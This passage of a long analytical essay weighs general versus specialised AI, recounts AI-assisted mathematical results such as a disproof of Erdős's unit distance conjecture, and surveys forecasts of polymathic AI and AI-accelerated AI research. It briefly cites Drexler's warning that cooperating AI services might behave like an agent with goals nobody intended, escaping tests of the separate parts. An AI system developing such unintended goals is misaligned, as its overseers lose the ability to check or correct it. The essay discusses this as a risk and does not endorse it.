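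This explanation attributes the result to the model's patience as well as its breadth. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* goes further and says the model's crucial contributions were to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians could have found a counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying the model's. Without the model's proof, though, they had no reason to meet and look for one.

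Litt concludes from this that if well-known problems stay open because the solution uses ideas from an area their specialists don't know, then specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. Don Swanson said much the same about medicine in the 1980s.

### How important mathematicians think it is

If a person had written the paper, Gowers would have recommended it "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt calls the disproof the first result by an AI working alone that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of what might come. Shankar thinks it shows that models can have original ideas and carry them out.

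Gowers first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which seemed possible without a major new idea. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the list might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that a much longer list would be needed for a related proof from the 2010s, in which Larry Guth and Nets Katz showed roughly how few different distances n points can have. But he doesn't expect AI to stay limited to proofs with short lists.

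Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything about geometry, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had thought, but it contains no powerful new geometric tool. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians have since used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, that pairs of numbers from any set must have either very many different sums or very many different products. The four found sets of real numbers for which this fails, but the conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

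### Whether it counts as a connection between fields

The disproof is the clearest case so far of a language model meeting the cross-domain condition. The result is correct and has already helped with a second problem. No one had previously used infinite class field towers to place points in a plane, and the model chose its tools by itself.

The two fields were already connected, however. Erdős used sums of two squares in 1946, and mathematicians later used class field towers to pack spheres in high-dimensional space and to design error-correcting codes. Sorting combinations into classes resembles a step that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used on a problem within number theory. The articles Swanson studied on fish oil and Raynaud's disease never cited each other, so by his measure those two literatures were further apart than these two branches of mathematics.

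The two branches were more closely connected than the people working in them. Wood, an expert on number fields, had never heard of the unit distance problem. Gowers had thought about the problem but lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Sawin and Tsimerman know enough about both branches, so the disproof does not fit the strongest reading of Friedman's definition, which requires the machine to find patterns that no human could. The model's advantage was that it could already use both subjects and could spend a long time on an unlikely idea.

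Both fields also share a standard of proof, which matters more than how far apart they are. In medicine, false links could make the real ones hard to find. In mathematics, few false links survive a careful reading of a proof or a computer check of a formal one, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas without misleading anyone. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in one test. If those had been 353 possible treatments for a disease, finding the nine that worked would have taken 353 trials.

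It is harder to check that a result is new than that it is true. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what seemed to be the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model alone. Within hours another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Wood also warns that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

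OpenAI expects the same ability to connect distant ideas to be useful in biology, materials science and medicine. The unit distance proof is only weak evidence for this, because reasoning alone can rarely show whether an idea in those fields is right.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The most famous result of the autumn might connect more distant areas. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between two unconnected areas. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians have not yet worked out which ideas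 in it are new. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes Alpöge as saying that "an astounding amount of mathematics is present in the argument". That shows breadth, but a long proof can draw on many areas without finding a new link between any of them.

A person also contributed much more to this proof than to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, says Alpöge seems to have played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof that had taken him almost 12 years without AI. It uses a completely different approach, and his former thesis adviser found no major gaps in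 it. If it holds up, people could prove the theorem without AI, whatever Claude's proof turns out to contain.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what AI can achieve without a new connection. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and AI-assisted searches have since found three of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists one of these curves with its 32 independent solutions, each dozens of digits long.

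Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new records use a technique Elkies devised in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer who searches for curves in his spare time, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ of them. Li has also extended the method by finding several more surfaces that work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that settling the question will take a new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected that the first records came from such an idea and that a higher rank would follow every week, but no such run of records followed.

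## The case for specialised systems instead of one polymath

A general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture partly because it could already use both of the fields involved, which is an argument for combining many fields in one system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should instead build the strongest possible specialists and combine them where necessary. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former AI research chief.

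### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The proposal starts from the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and left them poor at much else. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

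*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled a baby's fibres into a fixed random order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well. The brain relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring parts of the image, so it can't learn equally well from every kind of input.

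People are very useful despite these limits, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't need to be general either. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, because testing every possible skill would never end.

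Suppose one system has mastered 50 fields but needs a year to learn another, while a second has mastered none but needs only a week for each. If the second doesn't forget what it learns, it will have mastered more fields than the first within a year. For most purposes, ranking the two by how many fields they have already mastered would therefore put them in the wrong order.

But an SAI could itself become a polymath, because "any task humans can do" includes every subject on Friedman's lists. It could learn them in turn or adapt a separate copy to each. Measuring learning speed also requires a target level of performance. To time how long a system takes to outperform people at chemistry, someone has to compare its score with the best chemist's, which is the depth condition again. For Shakespeare, the target is as hard to define as before. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes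 a task "useful", which determines which tasks count.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as meaning that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert proved a stronger version for programs that learn from examples. All such programs score the same on cases they have not seen when their scores are averaged over every possible set of answers to those cases.

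For example, suppose the sun has risen every day so far, and three programs predict whether it will rise on each of the next two days. Each program gets a point for every correct prediction.

| What happens | Program A: rises, rises | Program B: doesn't, doesn't | Program C: rises, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, rises | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises, doesn't | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Doesn't, rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |
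| Doesn't, doesn't | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Program B, which predicts that the sun will never rise again, does as well on average as the others. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains why this always happens. Every set of answers has an inverse, with each answer reversed. A program that gets k of n cases right on the original gets n − k right on the inverse, so it averages n/2 over the pair.

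The result depends on weighting all four futures equally. Anyone who expects the sun to rise gives the first row more weight, and Program A then does better. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a program's success on new cases depends on how well it is aligned with the real world.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share structure that a single program can exploit. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces given data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, but real datasets usually compress well.

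To test how far this shared simplicity extends, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned useful patterns, although the tables have no spatial structure. A program biased towards simple explanations can therefore work in fields its designers never considered.

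The theorem is not evidence against a polymath, because Friedman's fields are a tiny and highly structured sample of all possible problems. It applies equally to human experts, since a Nobel-winning physicist would also average 50% over every possible set of answers. But Goldblum's results don't show that a polymath is possible either, because learning something in every field is much easier than beating the best person in each.

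Yampolskiy suggests that an agent could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. Strictly, it could not, because its method of choosing is itself an algorithm and would have the same average performance as any other. In practice, though, choosing can help a great deal. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes many standard algorithms as generic procedures that need a set of assumptions as input. One machine could use the same procedure with different assumptions for physics and for history.

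### General and universal intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument from December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Universal intelligence means performing well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and thinks brains and large AI models come close to this. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but finds it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could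 invent chess and build a 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have so little time and memory that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, since there are about 10³⁰⁸ different rules just for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, and a scientist loses nothing by failing to learn them.

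Friedman's machine only has to master fields that people already study, so it does not need universal intelligence. LeCun's low opinion of human chess even makes the depth condition look easier to meet, because H(f) is a low standard if the best people are far below what is possible.

### Whether specialists always win

Goldfeder and colleagues also have a practical argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Any system has limited computing power and memory, and whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at some of them, as it did with several of the physics models. They therefore think it very unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will beat the best specialist at either task.

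Recent evidence is mixed. GPT-6.2 is far worse than the specialised ESMFold2 at predicting protein shapes, but Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated robot. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general model might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts internally. That makes their prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general model's success to such parts.

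A polymathic AI only has to beat the best human in each field, so it could qualify even if each field had a specialised program, like AlphaFold, that performed better.

Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that language models can reach that goal, because errors accumulate as a model writes, as they do in a job with many steps. But this assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer and that the model never corrects itself. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture recovered from many failed attempts.

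### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes how many limited systems could do the work of a general one, an arrangement he calls "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, translates a document and stops. Drexler's main concern was safety, and he contrasts such services with a single powerful agent that pursues open-ended goals and modifies itself.

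Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Software can represent both a request and a service as lists of numbers, a and b, and compare them by cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A request at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to a service at (4, 3) and 0 to one at (4, −3), so the software sends it to the first. This can work with very many services, since by 2019 a program could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists of numbers like these in milliseconds.

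If no existing service can handle a request, another service develops a new one that can. This would make the collection general, and it resembles SAI's emphasis on learning new skills as needed.

Drexler models specialised AI services on the division of labour in human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, whose knowledge overlaps so little that they can train separately. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine a single system that could generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Language models have since made such a system much easier to imagine. One model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law, so several of Drexler's services may be the same model with different instructions.

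### SciAgent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a small version of such a system in *SciAgent*. A coordinator reads each problem, judges its subject and difficulty, and sends it to one of four teams, for mathematics, physics, chemistry or general exam questions. In the mathematics team, one agent writes a solution, another improves it and a third reviews it, and they repeat this until it passes enough reviews. The physics team can also run code and interpret diagrams. By default, every agent runs on the same general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

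| Competition | SciAgent | Average top-prize winner | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 36 out of 42 | 35.94 | 42 |
| International Mathematics Competition 2025 | 100 out of 100 | 89.08 | 100 |
| International Physics Olympiad 2024, theory | 27.6 out of 30 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 25.0 out of 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
| Chinese Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 264 out of 320 | Not given | 199 |

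SciAgent beat the average top-prize winner in every competition for which that average is available, but it beat the best contestant only in the Chinese competition. The contestants are students, so even beating the best of them in every competition would not show that SciAgent is better than the best physicist. Its chemistry team has not reached gold-medal standard, and it has not attempted a biology olympiad.

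SciAgent's scores are also somewhat uncertain because a language model marked the answers, and experts checked its marks instead of marking from scratch. For the 2025 physics olympiad, the marks for the parts of one question add up to 8.8, but the published total is 9.6. Correcting the total to 8.8 would lower SciAgent's overall score to 24.2, which is still above the average gold medallist's.

It is also unclear how much using several agents helped. Li and colleagues give examples of problems that SciAgent solved and a language model answering directly did not, but they compare SciAgent's competition totals only with human scores. Some of its performance must come from the mathematics and physics that Gemini had already learned.

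### Whether a team could be a polymath

Adding a superhuman specialist for each field is enough for the breadth condition only if the coordinator reliably chooses the right one. Suppose the right one scores 97, a wrong one scores 20 and the best human scores 95. If the coordinator chooses correctly with probability r, the team's average score is

97r + 20(1 − r).

This is above 95 only if the coordinator is right more than about 97.4% of the time.

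SciAgent sends each problem to a single team, so it has no procedure for finding the links that the cross-domain condition requires. Specialists could look for these links by asking each other questions. A specialist in Raynaud's disease could ask what makes blood less viscous, and a specialist in nutrition could suggest fish oil. Neither would need to know the other's subject. If each of 100 specialists asked all the others one question, they would need to give 9,900 answers, which computers could handle easily.

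A team of specialists works only if a member can say what is missing in terms the others understand. To ask a number theorist for help with the unit distance problem, a geometer would first have had to think of using number fields of increasing degree, and few geometers knew enough number theory to think of that. So some part of a polymathic team has to know a fair amount about several fields, even if it isn't the best at any of them.

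*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system in which a coordinator divides a question among agents specialising in different fields and simulations of individual scientists. Other agents then check the answers for contradictions and combine them. One tool searches for short paths between two concepts, such as from network theory to social stratification through social capital.

This is much like Swanson's A-B-C method and has the same weakness, since a path of real links may still be meaningless. MirrorMind's tests include picking a paper's actual co-author from a list of candidates and answering exam questions that span several fields. Both have known answers, so neither can show whether the system finds new connections.

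The easiest way to give a coordinator enough knowledge is to use a general language model. OpenAI's main protein experiment worked roughly like this, with GPT-6.2 designing shapes and specialised programs supplying the sequences. Such a team still includes a general model, and differs from a single polymath mainly in that its deepest expertise is in the specialised programs.

### Cost, reliability and checking

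How much training is needed depends on how much the fields share. Suppose mastering a field takes 60 units of training in common skills, such as reading and arithmetic, and 40 in the subject itself. Training 100 specialists from scratch would take 10,000 units, but training one model in all 100 fields would take 4,060, because it would learn the common skills once. Developers could save the same amount by adapting all the specialists from one general model.

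A small specialist is usually cheaper to run than a large general model, though a system like SciAgent loses some of that saving because it uses several agents and repeated reviews for each problem. A team of specialists is also easier to extend, because developers can add one without changing the others, whereas further training of a single model may damage skills it already has.

A team of specialised systems can be less reliable when a job passes through many of them, because one system's mistake can spoil the next one's work. Reviewers can catch many of these mistakes, but Drexler stresses that independent checks require diverse systems. SciAgent's default set-up lacks this diversity, because the same model writes and reviews the solutions and may miss its own mistakes. Even separately trained systems can share a weakness, as Go programs from several developers did with ring attacks.

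The best argument for a team of specialised systems is that it is easier to inspect. Engineters can test each component on its own task, and the messages between components leave a record of where an idea came from. That record would help anyone check whether a proposed link between two fields is new, although it would not show whether the link is true. But testing 100 specialists separately leaves 4,950 possible pairs untested. Drexler also warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent with goals that nobody intended, which tests of the separate parts could easily miss.

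## Mundie's forecast of three to five years and the arguments behind it

In October 2024, Craig Mundie told Thomas Friedman it was "quite conceivable" that polymathic AGI would arrive within three to five years. The Brooklyn Rail's *Dispatch 30* (2024) dates Friedman's column to 29 October, so the forecast covers October 2027 to October 2029. The column gives no reasons for these dates. Others have since argued for similar dates, mostly because they expect AI to speed up AI research.

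### What would count as success

The forecast succeeds if, by the end of October 2029, one system meets the depth, breadth and cross-domain conditions for the fields on Friedman's 2024 list. If such a system arrives before October 2027, that should also count as a success.

The forecast's failure would be easier to establish than its success. If the best chemist is still better at chemistry than any machine in November 2029, the forecast has failed, whatever machines can do in other fields. But if a machine surpassed everyone in the sciences while scholars still disagreed about the quality of its readings of Shakespeare, the forecast would have no clear result by the deadline.

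A lenient judge could instead use "polymathic" as Mundie did in 2022, to mean mastery of several domains. That standard is much easier to meet, so anyone scoring the forecast should choose a definition before the deadline.

"Quite conceivable" is hard to score because it isn't a probability. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

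| Reading of "quite conceivable" | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Mundie's wording fits either reading. If polymathic AGI does not arrive, he will have forecast well under the first reading and poorly under the second.

Mundie is firmer in the rest of the sentence, which Oman Observer reprinted. He says the next president will probably have to cope with the resulting changes in society, and the one after certainly will. Those two terms end in January 2029 and January 2033. The machine has to exist before it can change society, so he seems to put the chance above 50% for the first date and near 100% for the second. Weaker AI could also cause great social changes by then, but that would not make his forecast right.

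*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is much easier to grade than Mundie's forecast because it includes figures for particular dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Mundie gave no intermediate figures, so nobody can check in the same way whether his forecast is on schedule.

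### Forecasts of similar systems

Anthropic's forecast has the earliest date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. In March 2025, in recommendations to the US government quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. They would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", such as biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.

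This description comes close to the depth condition in many fields, but a system could fit the description by matching the winners without beating them, and "most disciplines" could leave out the humanities. It also doesn't require new links between fields. Amodei has been more guarded elsewhere, saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). The forecast period has now begun, and no published result shows a system at that level in biology.

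Eric Schmidt, Mundie's co-author, described a "San Francisco consensus" at a conference in March 2026. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), people he knows there expect a company with a thousand AI researchers to add perhaps a million research agents, limited only by its electricity supply. They expect the agents to improve AI so quickly that superintelligence arrives within two to three years, or between March 2028 and March 2029. Schmidt attributed this forecast to others and warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was not yet happening, and that the science for fully human-like agents did not exist.

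Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. This forecast is the closest of these to Mundie's in both date and content. It covers every field, though it requires a machine only to equal the best expert in each.

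Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it.

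Some forecasts concern only AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He distinguishes it from AI that can do all digital tasks. That second milestone is more relevant to a polymathic machine, because a superhuman AI researcher might still know less than human experts in other fields, such as art history.

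| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mundie, October 2024 | Polymathic AGI | "Quite conceivable" by October 2027 to October 2029 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that equals or beats Nobel winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| "San Francisco consensus", March 2026 | Superintelligence | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
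| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best expert in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, is more alarmed than most. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI risks, most think the extreme ones are a few years away rather than a few months.

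The November forecasts are not fully independent of one another. By Zvi's account, Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project changed their views largely in response to a single report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. If that report overstates the speed of progress, several of the forecasts probably give dates that are too early for the same reason.

Surveys and markets add little evidence about Mundie's forecast. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports a Gladstone AI poll in which staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. These staff know the systems better than outsiders do, but people who choose to work at such companies probably expect faster progress than AI researchers in general. The poll was also about self-improvement, not mastery of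 every field.

Manifold's *When will a single AI system demonstrate autonomous expert-level performance* is a prediction market on when one model will work at expert level in at least three very different domains. The model must use the same parameters for all of them, and independent experts must judge its work blind. Earlier in 2026, the prices implied a 28% chance before October 2027 and 48% before December 2029. Reaching expert level is much easier than beating everyone, and three domains are far fewer than Friedman's nine, so these prices would imply a low chance that Mundie's forecast comes true.

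However, traders had put only a few hundred units of play money into the market, and the prices look carelessly set. The implied chance rises by 8 percentage points between April and October 2028, but by only 2 points over the following 14 months. In a busier market, traders would probably have corrected this difference unless they had a reason for it.

### Trends in capability and computing power

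The simplest argument is that AI has improved quickly and will continue to do so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given rate of success, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon is now T₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches T after

D × log₂(T / T₀) months.

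OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was therefore roughly three hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take a little more than nine doublings. Forecasters have fitted doubling times of three and a half months and seven months to past models. Agents would reach a one-year horizon in mid-2029, just inside Mundie's window, at the shorter doubling time and in 2032 at the longer one.

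In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the charts behind many forecasts exaggerate what AI can do, because test designers choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam calculates that on OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

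The objection is right about the starting point, but OpenAI's figures still show rapid growth at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The horizon for any success rate between 23% and 35% therefore more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

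Growth in computing power is the usual explanation for such trends. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines it with better algorithms in a measure called effective compute. The gain in effective compute between two models is how many times more computing power the older model would have needed to match the newer one using the older algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and new algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

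Computing capacity may become harder to expand. Schmidt told Congress that the United States would be short of about 92 gigawatts of power by 2030, roughly the output of 60 nuclear plants, and he estimates that each gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion. He thinks American investors could raise $5 trillion over five years, and he sees no sign yet that larger models have stopped improving. Lifland and Kokotajlo, however, expect growth in training compute to slow, which is one reason forecasters care about whether AI can find better algorithms.

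A longer time horizon alone does not satisfy the depth condition, because a machine that could work for a year without help might do only what an average chemist does in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so the trend may become less certain just as it reaches the levels that matter.

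### One method for many fields

General methods have often worked far outside the domain their inventors had in mind. This matters to the forecast because covering nine fields by 2029 would be very unlikely if each field needed its own breakthrough. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives the example of the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and others now use to generate text and images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and those models are useful in many other subjects.

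Patel also had a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compare training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The main data improvements were better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers could develop without being experts in the subject matter. The result therefore does not clearly favour separate progress in each field.

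The general factor in benchmark scores supports this argument, but jaggedness limits what can be concluded from it. Suppose a model is 5 points below the best person in physics and 40 points below the best in art history, and gains 10 points a year in both. It would catch up with the physicist in six months and the art historian in four years. Even if progress is equal in every field, the model can't meet the breadth condition until it catches up in the field where it started furthest behind. Patel admits that some gaps are large, observing that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as a video editor.

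### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1964. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on. Good's machine would meet the breadth condition from the start. In modern versions of the argument, the first machine is superhuman only at AI research, and general ability would follow.

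The result depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first five doublings take about 40 months in total, compared with about 89 months if each takes 20% more time because the easy ideas run out. Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding improvements for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and puts the chance of such a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%.

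The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

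The measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

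Other reasons for caution are that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details could help others to speed up too. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

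Anthropic's employees made much larger claims. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and there is a simple reason why large individual gains need not speed up a whole company. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

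1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster (p = 0.55, s = 12), the whole job goes about 2 times faster. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times faster, because people would still need the same time for the other 45%. To go much faster, AI has to take over more kinds of work, including deciding which experiments to run.

In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human input. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training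 runs had gone wrong.

Google's figures are closer to METR's than the headlines suggest. Its internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so Google could rule out neither chance nor a real 30% speed-up. METR's figure for all developers was 40%. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to greater investment and computing power.

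Its leaders have been more enthusiastic. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in the same month that Gemini models were helping to create their successors. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* also quotes Vihan Jain, who leads the lab's work on recursive self-improvement. Jain wrote that the process speeds up when the team refining a model asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. These remarks and the October report can both be true, since AI can do much of the work behind each improvement without making improvements arrive sooner if each one takes more work than the last.

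Overall, the evidence supports a modest speed-up at the leading companies in 2026, probably larger at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But faster improvement on well-defined tasks would bring forward a polymathic machine only if the same methods also worked in fields where tasks are poorly defined.

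### From mathematics to other fields

Patel's view changed largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Some of this progress also involved connecting different fields, as in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

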